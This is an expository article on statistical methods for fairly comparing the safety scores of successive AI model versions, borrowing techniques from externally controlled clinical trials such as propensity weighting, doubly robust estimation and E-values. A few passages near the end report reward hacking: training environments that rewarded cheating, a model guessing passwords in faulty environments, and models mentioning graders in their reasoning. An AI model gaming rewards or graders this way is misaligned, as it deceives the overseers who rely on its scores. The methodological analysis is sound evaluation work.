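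Regulators reached different conclusions from much the same evidence. The FDA had raised concerns about confounding, but in March 2018 its panel voted 8 to 4 that the drug's potential benefit outweighed its risks, and the agency granted accelerated approval that month. In July the European committee leaned 26 to 5 against approval, but it adopted a positive opinion in November after its expert advisers called a direct comparison unnecessary. Health Canada's *Regulatory Decision Summary for Blincyto* (the drug's brand name) does not mention the historical controls. Health Canada based its conditional approval on the single-arm results and required the final reports of two further trials.

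According to the FDA, a later randomised trial found that three-year survival was 84.8% with blinatumomab and 69% with chemotherapy alone. But the patients in that trial had no detectable residual disease when they entered, so it is stronger evidence for the drug than for Amgen's comparison.

### When to start counting

One of the European assessors' objections was that Amgen had counted survival from the first dose rather than from a patient's first remission. Statisticians call the starting point time zero, and it has to mean the same thing in both groups.

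Suppose a drug has no effect and treatment takes two months to arrange. Tests find residual disease in 100 patients at the trial's hospitals and in 100 patients elsewhere, who will serve as controls. In each group, 20 patients relapse in the first two months and another 40 in the next ten, which leaves 40 in remission at one year. But the 20 early relapses at the trial's hospitals happen before treatment, so those patients never enter the trial. Of the 80 who do, 40 (50%) are in remission a year after the test, compared with 40% of the controls, so the drug appears to raise the remission rate by 10 percentage points.

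This is immortal time bias. The name refers to the two months in which the treated patients could not have relapsed, because a relapse would have ruled them out for treatment. The remedy is to apply the same rule to the controls. Excluding the 20 who relapsed early leaves 80 controls, of whom 40 are in remission at one year, and the difference between the groups disappears.

Amgen's BLAST trial had a short gap of this kind. The median wait between the test for residual disease and the first dose was 14 days, and patients who relapsed during screening could not take part. Amgen therefore excluded controls who relapsed within 14 days of their test. A single cutoff can't reproduce a wait that varied from patient to patient, but the controls' median relapse-free survival was 8.3 months, so an error of a few days matters little.

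Counting from first remission could have biased the comparison more. The BLAST patients had generally gone longer between diagnosis and the baseline test, and they had to stay relapse-free during that time to be eligible as first-remission patients. Unless the analysts corrected for it, the earlier starting point would have counted those relapse-free months in the drug's favor. Lambert and colleagues see a similar risk with CAR-T therapy, in which a laboratory modifies the patient's own immune cells before treatment, because the wait for treatment varies so much.

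Conversation logs can have the same problem. If a new version takes over a chat only after the fifth message, it never receives the chats that users abandoned before then, perhaps because of a bad reply. A fair comparison would measure both versions from the sixth message and include only chats that got that far.

### Checkpoints chosen for their scores

A released model has also passed a kind of screening, because the developer chose to release it. The developer may have tested many checkpoints during training and picked one partly for its safety score.

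Suppose there are 20 candidates, and each would fail on 10% of prompts in the long run, just as the old version would. The developer tests each on 500 prompts, and the candidates' failures are independent. Their measured failure rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 rates will average about 7.5%, which is about 1.9 standard deviations below the mean. The old version, tested once, fails on about 10%. The developer can truthfully report that the measured failure rate fell by a quarter, even though no candidate was safer than the old version.

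The solution is to test the chosen checkpoint again on prompts that were not used to choose it. Repeating the same 500 prompts is not enough, since those prompts may have happened to miss its weak spots.

The developer may have chosen the old version in a similar way, by releasing the candidate with the highest score. If so, comparing the two versions' original scores partly offsets the luck in each. Retesting only the old version on new prompts removes the luck from its score but not from the new version's, so this comparison can be more biased even though it seems more careful.

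The tested checkpoint may not be the released one. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) bases its conclusions about cybersecurity and AI self-improvement on "near-final checkpoints".

### Test items chosen because the old model failed them

The choice of test items can distort a comparison far more. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks, the difficult test conversations mentioned earlier, around cases that its existing models handled poorly. This was sensible because models were passing nearly all of its older tests, which left little room to measure further improvement. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI also used conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors.

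Suppose two equally safe versions of a model are run on the same 10,000 prompts. Each fails on 500, and the failures are independent, so the prompts the old version fails on are no harder than average for the new one. On a test built from the old version's 500 failures, the old version fails every prompt and the new version fails about 25, or 5%. The failure rate seems to have fallen from 100% to 5%, even though the new version is no safer. A test built from the new version's failures would give the opposite result.

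A significance test takes the prompts as given, so it can't correct for how the developer picked them. OpenAI uses an exact paired McNemar test, which takes the prompts on which two versions disagree and tests whether the disagreements favour one version more often than chance would explain. In the example, all of the about 475 disagreements favour the new version, so the result would be overwhelmingly significant despite how the prompts were picked.

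Full independence is an extreme assumption, because successive versions usually share much of their training and so probably share many weak spots. If the new version failed on 400 of the same 500 prompts, the apparent drop in the failure rate would be smaller, from 100% to 80%, but it would still be false.

### Why rerunning the old version is not enough

In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, the old version failed at random, so a second run brought its failure rate back to the true 10%. Real failures are partly random and partly consistent. Suppose the old version always fails on 250 of the 10,000 prompts, perhaps because it misreads a certain kind of request. On the other 9,750 it fails at random about 2.6% of the time, which adds 250 failures. The developer collects all 500 failed prompts and runs the old version on them again. The 250 consistent failures recur, along with about 6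 of the random ones, so the old version now fails on 51% of the test, while the new version still fails on about 5%.

The new version has just as many faults overall, but most of them are among the 9,500 prompts that the developer left out.

To remove the rest of the bias, the developer has to choose the prompts differently, for example by drawing them at random. In a random sample of 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts, each version fails on about 50. However, most of the testing effort goes to prompts that both versions pass, and if failures are very rare, a sample of 1,000 may contain none.

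Running both versions on the whole pool and saving every prompt that either one fails gives a smaller test to keep and reuse. In the first example, this test has 975 prompts (500 plus 500, minus the 25 that both fail), and each version fails 500 of them. The test preserves the full difference between the versions, since a prompt that both pass adds nothing to that difference.

Taking equal numbers of failures from each version hides the difference in safety between them. Suppose the old version fails on 500 of the 10,000 prompts and the new one on 100, and the developer takes 100 failures from each. If the versions fail independently, the old version will fail on its own 100 prompts and about 5 of the new version's, while the new version will fail on its own 100 and about 1 of the old version's. The totals are 105 and 101, although the old version fails five times as often. The developer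 should take all the failures, or the same fraction of each version's, and should search equally hard for failures in both. Testers who have spent a year attacking the old version and a week attacking the new one will mostly have found the old one's faults.

Another option is to use prompts on which a third model failed. OpenAI's fairness test has more than 600 prompts on which GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, showed high rates of bias. Choosing prompts this way should not favour GPT-5.5 Instant or GPT-5.3 Instant unless one resembles GPT-4o-mini more than the other. OpenAI found no statistically meaningful difference between the two Instant models.

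### Reading scores on selected tests

A test made of past failures fairly measures whether a developer has fixed the faults it knew about, but it is much weaker evidence that the model is safer overall. How much weaker depends on which models produced the failures, and OpenAI doesn't name them for its Production Benchmarks. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August version of GPT-5 Instant in every category, but slightly worse than the October version in four. If the August version produced many of the failures, its low scores are partly due to how the test cases were selected, though real improvement between August and October would produce the same pattern.

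Results are easier to interpret when the newer model does worse. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant gave acceptable responses to 70.3% of the test conversations about gore, down from 86.7% for GPT-5.3 Instant, and to 80.6% of those about sexual content, down from 85.7%. Choosing test conversations where older models failed tends to favour newer models, so it can't explain these declines.

GPT-5.5 Instant also made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.3 Instant on conversations that users had flagged, but selection could explain that result. It improved on two other sets of difficult prompts as well, one of them made up of medical, legal and financial questions. Those results are better evidence because OpenAI did not build the sets from flagged errors.

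OpenAI has also compared versions in live use through A/B tests, in which different users get different versions over the same period. These tests provide a concurrent control, and their conversations are not chosen because earlier models failed in them. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI reported early A/B results alongside its offline tests, which mostly used very long conversations containing bad replies from past models. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor offline but better in live use, with high statistical confidence. Most of the other live results were too uncertain to confirm or contradict the offline scores, because bad replies were extremely rare and the A/B tests were small.

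## Matching and weighting to make the groups comparable

An A/B test gives a developer two groups of conversations from the same weeks. Without one, the developer has to compare conversations from before and after an update, and the two sets may contain different kinds of requests. Cancer researchers deal with differences between groups of patients by pairing similar patients or weighting some patients more than others, and both methods also work on conversations.

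Matching and weighting are unnecessary for single replies if the developer can still run the old checkpoint on the same prompts as the new one. They are meant for live logs, where each conversation used only one version, and for retired models for which only saved transcripts remain. Developers can sometimes use a weaker form of weighting when they have only the old model's published scores.

### An example with live traffic

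Suppose a developer has logs of 1,000 conversations with the old version and 1,000 with the new one. A classifier has labelled each conversation as hard or easy from the user's first message alone.

| | Old version | Failure rate | New version | Failure rate | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 750 | 20% | 250 | 12% | 8 points |
| Easy | 250 | 4% | 750 | 3% | 1 point |
| All | 1,000 | 16% | 1,000 | 5.25% | 10.75 points |

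The overall improvement of 10.75 points is larger than the improvement on either kind of conversation. If both versions had received the same mix, the overall improvement would be an average of 8 and 1, which can't exceed 8. Part of the 10.75 points must therefore come from the traffic becoming easier. The size of that part depends on which mix of conversations the developer wants the answer to apply to.

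### Choosing the confounders

The analyst first lists factors that affect the outcome and may differ between the groups. For the blinatumomab comparison, Lambert and colleagues suggest age, sex, time since diagnosis, year of diagnosis, white blood cell count, the genetics of the leukaemia and the level of residual disease. For conversations, the list might include the topic, the language, how explicit the request is and whether the same user has tried similar requests before.

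Each factor used for matching or weighting has to be fixed before the treatment can affect it, as the user's first message is. Conversation length is unsuitable because a bad reply may end a conversation early or prolong it.

The date predicts the version perfectly, since every conversation before the update was with the old version and every later one with the new. The analyst therefore can't adjust for the date, because no date has conversations with both versions to compare. If something else happened at about the same time, such as the start of the school year, the analyst can adjust for it only through its effects on recorded features, such as a rise in requests for help with homework.

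### Estimating the propensity score

Here, the propensity score e(x) is the probability that a conversation with features x comes from the new version's logs. In the example, the analyst can find it by counting. The pooled logs contain 1,000 hard conversations, 250 of them with the new version, so e = 1/4 for a hard conversation and 3/4 for an easy one.

Counting stops working when there are many features. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, and most of those would contain no conversations. The usual solution is to fit a logistic regression to the pooled data:

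ln[e(x) / (1 − e(x))] = α₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

Each α measures how much a feature raises or lowers the odds that a conversation comes from the new version. A more flexible machine-learning classifier can also estimate these odds.

In 1983 the statisticians Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved that among units with the same propensity score, the measured features have the same distribution in both groups. Matching on this single number is therefore enough to balance those features. Two conversations with a score of 0.4 may differ in topic and language, but the differences balance out across many such conversations.

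The name "propensity score" can mislead, because nobody randomly assigned these units to groups. A patient treated ten years before a trial had no probability of entering it. The score only describes how typical a patient with given characteristics is of the trial group rather than the controls. As a practical test, Lambert and colleagues suggest asking whether such a patient could have received the new drug if treated at one of the trial's hospitals.

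### Matching

After estimating the scores, the analyst can pair each treated unit with the control whose score is closest, usually rejecting pairs whose scores differ by more than a set limit. The estimate is the average difference within the pairs. This method is easy to explain to people who have never heard of a propensity score, which is probably one reason it is popular.

Matching can also change which mix of conversations the estimate applies to, without anyone noticing. In the example, all 250 hard conversations with the new version can be matched to hard conversations with the old one. But the new version has 750 easy conversations and the old version has only 250, so if each old conversation can be used only once, 500 new ones go unmatched. The matched sample is half hard and half easy, and the average difference is 4.5 points. That is the correct effect for an even mix, which neither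 version received. If the analyst uses each old easy conversation three times, every new conversation has a match and the average difference is 2.75 points, which is the effect on the new version's own traffic.

### Weighting

Weighting keeps all the conversations but counts some more than others. *Targeted Learning for Externally Controlled Trials and Beyond* (Fang and He, 2026) uses a general form that covers all the usual weights. The analyst picks a function h(x) that sets how much each kind of unit counts in the target population. Treated units then get the weight h(x)/e(x), and controls get h(x)/(1 − e(x)).

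| Effect | h(x) | Weight, new version | Weight, old version | Failure rate, old to new | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATE (both groups combined) | 1 | 1/e | 1/(1 − e) | 12% to 7.5% | 4.5 points |
| ATT (new traffic) | e | 1 | e/(1 − e) | 8% to 5.25% | 2.75 points |
| ATC (old traffic) | 1 − e | (1 − e)/e | 1 | 16% to 9.75% | 6.25 points |
| Overlap | e(1 − e) | 1 − e | e | 12% to 7.5% | 4.5 points |

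For the ATT, each new conversation keeps a weight of 1. An old hard conversation gets (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3, and an old easy one gets (3/4)/(1/4) = 3. After weighting, the 750 old hard conversations count as 250 and the 250 old easy ones count as 750, which matches the new version's mix. The old version's weighted failure rate is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 4% = 8%. This is 2.75 points above the new version's 5.25%, about a quarter of the raw gap.

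The overlap weights give the most influence to the kinds of units that are common in both groups. *Integrating Randomized Controlled Trial and External Control Data Using Balancing Weights* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) explains that in ordinary treatment comparisons these are the patients for whom the choice of treatment is least certain. No overlap weight can exceed 1, so a few unusual units can't dominate the estimate. But it can be hard to describe the overlap population. The overlap effect equals the ATE in this example only because e(1 − e) happens to be 3/16 for both hard and easy conversations.

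Wang, Hong and colleagues also question using the combined population as a target, because its make-up depends on how much data each source supplies. Suppose the developer had kept 10,000 old conversations instead of 1,000, in the same 3-to-1 mix. The ATE would rise from 4.5 to 5.9 points even though neither version had changed. The overlap effect would also change, to about 3.1 points, but the ATT and ATC would stay the same.

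### Checking the balance

Next, before looking at any outcomes, the analyst checks whether weighting has made the groups similar. For each feature, the analyst usually divides the difference between the groups' averages by the feature's standard deviation. A common rule of thumb is that the result should be below 0.1. In the example, the result for difficulty is about 1.2 before weighting and zero afterwards.

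When there are many features, the first attempt often fails the check, and the analyst has to revise the propensity model. An analyst who can see the outcomes while revising could easily stop at the version that gives the answer they want. Lambert and colleagues want researchers to publish the full plan beforehand and to use only external controls recruited after publication. The second requirement would rule out most comparisons with old data. A developer could meet both by publishing its plan a few weeks before an update and then collecting the old version's logs until the update.

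A balance table can show only that the groups match on the features it includes. If the old version's hard conversations were mostly jailbreaks and the new version's were mostly long medical questions, a table that listed only difficulty could show the same share of hard conversations in both groups, but the comparison would still be unfair.

### Estimating the uncertainty

Uneven weights have a cost. The old version's 250 easy conversations now stand in for 750, and they contain only about 10 failures. One failure more or less among them changes the result by 0.3 points. Bertolini, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials*, express this cost as an effective sample size. When the weights average 1, as they do here, it is the number of controls divided by the average squared weight:

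1,000 / [(750 × (1/3)² + 250 × 3²) / 1,000] ≈ 429

So the 1,000 old conversations provide about as much information as 429 from the right mix would. The figure is approximate because it assumes outcomes vary equally among hard and easy conversations.

If the conversations are independent and the new mix is fixed, the 95% confidence interval for the ATT runs from about 0.4 to 5.1 points. The update probably helped, but the benefit could be close to zero. The interval for the unadjusted gap, about 8.1 to 13.4 points, looks much more convincing but excludes the adjusted estimate.

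Standard formulas for such intervals often treat the weights as known, although the analyst estimated them from the same data. Campbell and Remiro-Azócar (2025), in *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators*, recommend a bootstrap instead. The analyst draws many random samples from the original data, with repeats allowed, and redoes the whole analysis on each, including estimating the weights. The spread of the results measures the uncertainty. With chat logs, it would be sensible to draw users instead of conversations, since one persistent user may account for many failures.

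### What has to be true

The adjusted figure estimates the update's effect only under three conditions. One is consistency, which requires that a treatment have no hidden versions. If the old logs mix two undeclared versions of the model, the result reflects an average of the two.

Matching and weighting also assume that no unmeasured confounder remains. Fang and He distinguish the effect that a trial with both treatments would have measured from the comparison that externally controlled trials often make, between the new treatment in the trial and the old one elsewhere. For an October update, the developer wants to compare the new and old versions in October, but it only has data on the old version from August. The two comparisons agree if the old version would have failed equally often in both months on conversations with the same recorded features, which the developer can't confirm from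 the logs.

The third condition is common support, which means that every kind of new conversation must also occur among the old ones. Suppose the update also lets users upload images, and a tenth of the new conversations include one. No old conversation includes an image, so e = 1 for these and the weight e/(1 − e) is undefined. The developer can leave these conversations out, but then the result no longer covers all the new traffic. The ATT doesn't require the reverse, because old conversations of a kind that has since disappeared get a weight of zero.

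Support can also be thin. If the logs held only 10 old easy conversations, each would have to represent 75 new ones. Analysts often cap weights this large or drop the conversations that need them, but Lambert and colleagues warn that either step also changes the population the estimate describes.

Lambert and colleagues add that one patient's treatment must not affect another patient's outcome. This assumption is usually safe for external controls, since a small trial will hardly influence patients elsewhere. It is less safe for chatbots because users share jailbreaks, so a jailbreak that one person finds in the new version can cause failures in many other conversations.

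### Predicting the missing outcomes

The analyst can fit an outcome model to the old conversations instead of reweighting them. The model estimates μ₀(x), the old version's failure rate on conversations with features x. The analyst applies it to every new conversation, averages the predictions and subtracts the new version's actual failure rate. In the example, the predictions are 20% for hard conversations and 4% for easy ones, which average 8% over the new traffic, so the difference is again 2.75 points.

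The two approaches agree here because there is only one feature. With many features, they can fail in different ways. If the old version never had a certain kind of conversation, such as one with images, an outcome model will still produce a prediction for it by extending a pattern from other conversations. Weighting at least makes the gap visible, because the weights become enormous or undefined.

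Bertolini and colleagues see this ability to extrapolate partly as an advantage. They work for Unlearn.AI, which builds "digital twins", machine-learning models that predict how each patient would have done under standard care. Such models can learn from larger and more varied data than matching can use, and researchers can test their predictions against real outcomes in patients whose data were not used to train the models. Even so, Bertolini and colleagues advise researchers to "use data when you can, models when you must".

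### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust method combines the two approaches, and its estimate approaches the truth in large samples if either the propensity model or the outcome model is correct. For the ATT, Bertolini and colleagues give this formula, in which n₁ is the number of treated units and Y is the outcome:

ATT = (1/n₁) Σ_treated [Y − μ₀(x)] − (1/n₁) Σ_controls [e(x)/(1 − e(x))] × [Y − μ₀(x)]

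The first sum is the outcome-model estimate. The second corrects it for the outcome model's error, as measured on the controls. Because Y here is a failure, an improvement gives a negative estimate.

Suppose the analyst's outcome model wrongly predicts a 16% failure rate for every conversation. On its own, it gives the raw answer, 5.25 − 16 = −10.75 points. Among the old conversations, its predictions are 4 points too low for hard ones and 12 points too high for easy ones. With the correct ATT weights, the average error (actual minus predicted) is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 12 = −8 points. Subtracting −8 from −10.75 gives the correct answer, −2.75 points.

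Suppose the outcome model is right but the propensity model is wrong and gives every conversation the same weight. The outcome model's errors average zero among the hard conversations and zero among the easy ones, so the average error is zero even with the wrong weights, and the estimate is again −2.75. If both models are wrong in these ways, the average error is 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 12 = 0, so nothing is corrected and the estimate is again −10.75.

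Fang and He tested this on simulated trials with 200 treated patients, 300 controls and poor overlap between them. The true effect was 13.6 percentage points. Outcome modelling alone, with a wrong model, gave an average estimate of 23.6. Their doubly robust method gave 13.6 with the same wrong outcome model and a correct propensity model. With both models wrong it gave 12.5, and weighting alone was slightly closer at 13.9. The wrong propensity model evidently caused little error in this simulation, but another might cause much more. The usual confidence intervals were also too narrow, containing the true effect only 89 to 92% of the time instead of 95%. Bootstrap intervals contained it 94 to 97% of the time.

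In *A Comparison of Methods for Estimating the Average Treatment Effect*, Wang, Wu and Chen (2025) tested a broader set of ten methods in simulated trials with about 50 treated patients each. The doubly robust methods generally had the least bias. But when common support failed, some of them had false positive rates far above the intended 5%, and matching on the propensity score was safer. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend a doubly robust method as the main analysis if researchers can justify common support in advance, and matching otherwise.

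They also hid an important confounder from the analysis. All ten methods gave biased answers, and no choice among them helped.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

An analyst can't adjust for a confounder that nobody recorded, but can work out how strong one would have to be to explain the result. The usual measure is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. Wang and colleagues describe it as the minimum strength of association that a hidden confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the effect.

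In the example, suppose the logs don't record whether a user is deliberately trying to get around the model's rules. Let such users be *a* times as common among the old conversations as among new ones of the same difficulty, and let them make failure *b* times as likely. Suppose also that the two versions are equally safe. The most misleading case is one in which every old conversation involves such a user and a fraction 1/*a* of the new ones do. If the failure rate with other users is *r*, the old version fails at a rate of *br*, and the new version at

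br/a + r(1 − 1/a) = r(a + b − 1)/a

The old version then appears to fail more often by a factor of

ab/(a + b − 1)

The adjusted failure rates were 8% and 5.25%, a ratio of 1.52. To find the E-value, set *a* and *b* both equal to E and solve E²/(2E − 1) = 1.52:

E = 1.52 + √(1.52 × 0.52) ≈ 2.4

A hidden factor that was 2.4 times as common among the old conversations and made failure 2.4 times as likely could explain the whole result. If either association were weaker, the other would have to be stronger to explain it.

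Whether an E-value of 2.4 is large depends on the subject. Difficulty, which the developer did record, is a useful comparison here. It was three times as common among the old conversations (75% against 25%) and made the old version fail five times as often (20% against 4%). A second, unrecorded factor that strong would be more than enough to explain away the result. An even weaker one could make the result statistically inconclusive, because the lower end of the 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.07, which has an E-value of only 1.3.

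The E-value does not show whether such a confounder exists, and it does not cover a change of judge, errors in labelling the conversations or a lack of common support. It also offers little protection against confounders in the model itself. A larger pretraining run, for example, affects every new conversation and no old one, so *a* is infinite, and the run would have to cut failures by only about a third to explain the result. Wang and colleagues advise caution in interpreting E-values, and a developer that quoted 2.4 as proof of a robust finding would be ignoring that advice.

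### When only published averages exist

If a drug company has only the controls' published averages, it can't reweight the controls. It can instead use matching-adjusted indirect comparison (MAIC) to reweight its own patients to resemble them.

Suppose the old version has been retired, and all that remains is a report that 75% of its conversations were hard and 16% ended in failure. The developer still has the new version's logs. MAIC gives each new conversation a weight of exp(βx), where x is 1 for a hard conversation and 0 for an easy one, and β is the number that makes the weighted average of x equal the published 75%:

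250 exp(β) / [250 exp(β) + 750] = 0.75

The solution is exp(β) = 9, so each hard conversation counts nine times as much as an easy one. The new version's weighted failure rate is 0.75 × 12% + 0.25 × 3% = 9.75%, which is 6.25 percentage points below the published 16%.

This is the ATC, the only effect the developer can calculate from these averages alone. The ATT requires the old version's failure rate on the new traffic, and the developer can't work that out from an overall rate of 16% without knowing how many of the failures came from hard conversations. Campbell and Remiro-Azócar point out that drug regulators usually want the ATT, so a company with only a competitor's averages may have a good estimate of the ATC but not the estimate the regulator wants.

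With several features, MAIC finds a β for each. Published tables rarely give more than the average and spread of each feature separately, so the weighted groups may still differ in how the features combine. If a report says that 75% of conversations were hard and 40% were not in English, the weights can match both figures but still give the wrong share of conversations that were both hard and not in English. Matching many features at once also shrinks the effective sample, and sometimes no set of positive weights can match them all.

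The assumptions are stronger too. The analyst has to have measured everything that affects the outcome or changes the size of the effect, which Lambert and colleagues say is widely recognised as very hard. Campbell and Remiro-Azócar point out that MAIC is doubly robust only if the outcome changes linearly with the matched features, contrary to a common belief that it always is. Yes-or-no outcomes seldom meet this condition. They recommend adding an outcome model, as in the doubly robust formula above. In their simulations, this was more precise than weighting alone and gave protection if either the weighting model or the outcome model was wrong.

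For AI models, MAIC is probably most useful to outsiders studying a withdrawn model, but the published report often won't describe the test's make-up. Scores by category are more helpful. If a developer reports that the old version failed on 20% of hard conversations and 4% of easy ones, anyone can average those rates over the new mix and get the ATT of 2.75 points. This works only if both reports define the categories the same way.

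### Comparing models in the environments they share

Matching also applies to comparisons of how models behave during reinforcement learning. This training uses environments, which are simulated tasks with a way of scoring the result, and the mix can change from one model to the next. Anthropic describes such a change in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. An audit found that around half of the company's computer-use environments rewarded cheating or made it possible, and Anthropic temporarily removed them from future training runs. A later model might therefore seem to cheat less than Mythos 5.1 just because its environments offered fewer opportunities.

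One remedy is to compare two models only in the environments they share. This is exact matching on the environment, and it ensures common support by excluding environments that only one model has.

Restricting the comparison to environments both models share also changes what it measures. Suppose half of a model's training episodes take place in faulty environments that reward it for guessing passwords. It guesses them in 4% of those episodes and never in the others, so its overall rate is 2%. If the developer removes the faulty environments before training the next model, the two models share only the remaining ones, where the older model's rate is zero.

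The shared set is better for testing whether the two models behave differently under the same conditions. But it leaves out the environments where the older model guessed passwords, so its figure for that behavior is zero, and anyone who uses the figure should disclose the omission. The full mix includes those environments, but it can't support a fair comparison with a model that trained on different tasks.

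### Adjusting for the length of responses

OpenAI made a different kind of adjustment for GPT-5.5 Instant, correcting scores for response length. HealthBench, which tests how well models handle health questions, and HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' uses, award points for each criterion a response meets, so longer responses have more chances to earn points. OpenAI ran several models at different verbosity settings to estimate how much length alone affected scores. On HealthBench Professional, it now deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter responses.

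GPT-5.5 Instant's responses on this test averaged 2,775 characters, against 2,285 for GPT-5.3 Instant. Its score was 6.9 points higher before the adjustment (40.7 against 33.8) and 5.5 points higher after it (38.4 against 32.9).

In another comparison, the adjustment reversed the result. On HealthBench Hard, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 1.7 points below GPT-5.1 Instant before adjustment. But its responses were shorter, and after adjustment for length it scored 1.3 points higher.

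Adjusting for a confounder such as the difficulty of a user's first message removes a difference that the update did not cause, because that difficulty is settled before the model replies. The length of the reply also affects the score and differs between the versions, but it is partly a result of training, so adjusting for it removes part of the update's effect.

The two gains therefore correspond to different estimands. The 6.9-point gain is the new version's total effect on the score, including the effect of longer responses. The 5.5-point gain estimates the effect if both versions had written responses of the same length. If the extra text is padding that incidentally satisfies a few criteria, the adjusted figure is the better guide to usefulness. But the adjustment removes a real improvement if the extra text warns a doctor about a drug interaction. OpenAI acknowledges both possibilities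 and publishes both sets of scores.

The adjusted figure also assumes that length acquired through training affects the score as much as length produced by a verbosity setting. Testing several settings is still better than comparing naturally long and short responses, because questions that call for long answers may also be harder.

In a test of harmful responses, the same adjustment for response length could hide the entire effect of a successful safety intervention. Suppose safety training works only by making a model refuse more often, and refusals are short. Both versions give harmful help in 40% of their long responses and none of their short ones. The old version gives long responses to 50 of 100 dangerous requests and the new version to 20, so harmful responses fall from 20 to 8. An analyst who adjusted for length would compare the versions separately on short and long responses, find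 no difference in either group, and conclude that the training had done nothing.

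## When the test changes between versions

Matching, weighting and length adjustment all assume that a failure recorded for the old version means the same thing as a failure recorded for the new one. That may be false if the developer changed the test between versions.

### Outcomes that depend on the source

The usual notation, Y(1) and Y(0), labels a patient's outcome by treatment alone. *Leveraging External Controls in Clinical Trials* (Liu, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a label for the source of the data. For a patient on the standard treatment, Y¹(0) is the outcome as the new trial would measure it, and Y⁰(0) is the outcome as the external source would measure it. The two can differ if laboratories use different techniques, as they did for residual disease in the blinatumomab comparison, or if different reviewers decide what counts as an event.

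A single-arm trial with external controls compares Y¹(1) with Y⁰(0). Averaged over the trial's patients, that comparison has two parts:

E[Y¹(1) − Y⁰(0)] = E[Y¹(1) − Y¹(0)] + E[Y¹(0) − Y⁰(0)]

The first part is the ATT. The second, which Liu and colleagues call *b*, is the systematic difference between the sources, unrelated to the drug. Nobody in a single-arm trial provides Y¹(0), so the data can't show whether *b* is zero. Researchers could estimate *b* if the trial had even a small control group.

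For models, let Y(v, s) be the failure rate of version v under evaluation suite s. A developer that publishes the old version's score from suite 1 and the new version's score from suite 2 is reporting

Y(new, 2) − Y(old, 1) = [Y(new, 2) − Y(old, 2)] + [Y(old, 2) − Y(old, 1)]

The first bracket is the difference between the versions under suite 2, and the second is the suite's drift. Suppose the failure rates are as follows.

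| | Suite 1 | Suite 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% | 5% |
| New version | not run | 6% |

The old version fails on 10% of suite 1, and the new version fails on 6% of suite 2. The published failure rate therefore falls by 4 points, but the new version is 1 point worse, because the old version fails on only 5% of suite 2. The easier suite lowers the rate by 5 points (the drift), and the change of version raises it by 1.

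The comparison also depends on the empty cell, the new version's failure rate on suite 1. If that rate would be 11%, the new version is one percentage point worse on both suites. If it would be 8%, the new version is safer on suite 1 and less safe on suite 2, so we can't say which version is safer without specifying the suite. The estimand should therefore include the suite, along with the population and the endpoint.

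### What can drift

The prompts are only one part of a suite, and a change in any of the other parts can move the score.

- **Items.** Developers add harder prompts when models start passing nearly all the old ones.
- **Category definitions.** For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI merged its "harassment" category into "hate" and renamed "violence" as "gore". The renaming changed no prompts, but the merger did. If a model passes 90% of 100 hate prompts and 70% of 300 harassment prompts, it passes 75% of the merged set, and anyone comparing that with the old "hate" score would see a drop of 15 points.
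- **The judge and its scoring rule.** OpenAI's standard tests score only the last reply in a conversation. Its newer mental health tests, with simulated users, score every reply. A conversation with one bad reply out of ten, in the middle, is a pass under the old rule and 90% under the new one.
- **Software.** OpenAI rewrote its implementation of HealthBench and recomputed the scores of older models to match.
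- **Sampling settings.** These include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the number of attempts per prompt.
- **The reasoning setting.** Many models can work through a problem in writing before they answer, and testers can often switch this off. Gray Swan, a company that tests models against attacks, thought it had done so for some Claude models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a default in Anthropic's API (the interface through which other software uses the models) had changed, and the runs labelled "without thinking" had reasoning switched on. Earlier system cards contained the mislabelled results.
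- **The model itself.** A provider can put a new version behind an unchanged API name, so that a tester who reruns "the old model" is testing something else.

Researchers have long known about the last problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks and found large changes on several of them. They also measured how often a single version gave a different answer when asked again, and reported rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Few studies since then have included such a check.

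Kaplan also describes a more recent study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Unlike the developer, outsiders often don't know when a model has been replaced.

### Rerunning the old version

The best remedy is to run the old version under suite 2, which provides the missing figure. Anthropic did something close to this when it measured how often models mention a grader in their reasoning without having been told of one. It ran Claude Opus 5 anew on tasks from 16 coding environments and used the same judge for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The rates were similar, though the conditions differed slightly because Mythos 5.1's transcripts came from its training run.

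If reruns take too much time or money, as they do with human judges or tasks that take hours, the developer can rerun only a sample. This sample is equivalent to the small control group that Liu and colleagues want inside a trial. It shows how far the old version's scores shift between suites, and the developer can then apply that shift to the rest of the old results.

Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off in estimating the shift. A developer could estimate it separately for each topic, but with few reruns per topic the estimates would be noisy. Assuming the same shift for every topic makes the estimate less noisy, but biases it if, for example, the new judge is stricter only about medical advice.

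A rerun removes the drift between suites, but not the bias of a suite built from the old version's failures.

### Anchor items

When the old version is no longer available, the developer's next best option is to compare the versions only on anchor items. These are prompts that stay in every edition of the suite, with the same settings and the same judge.

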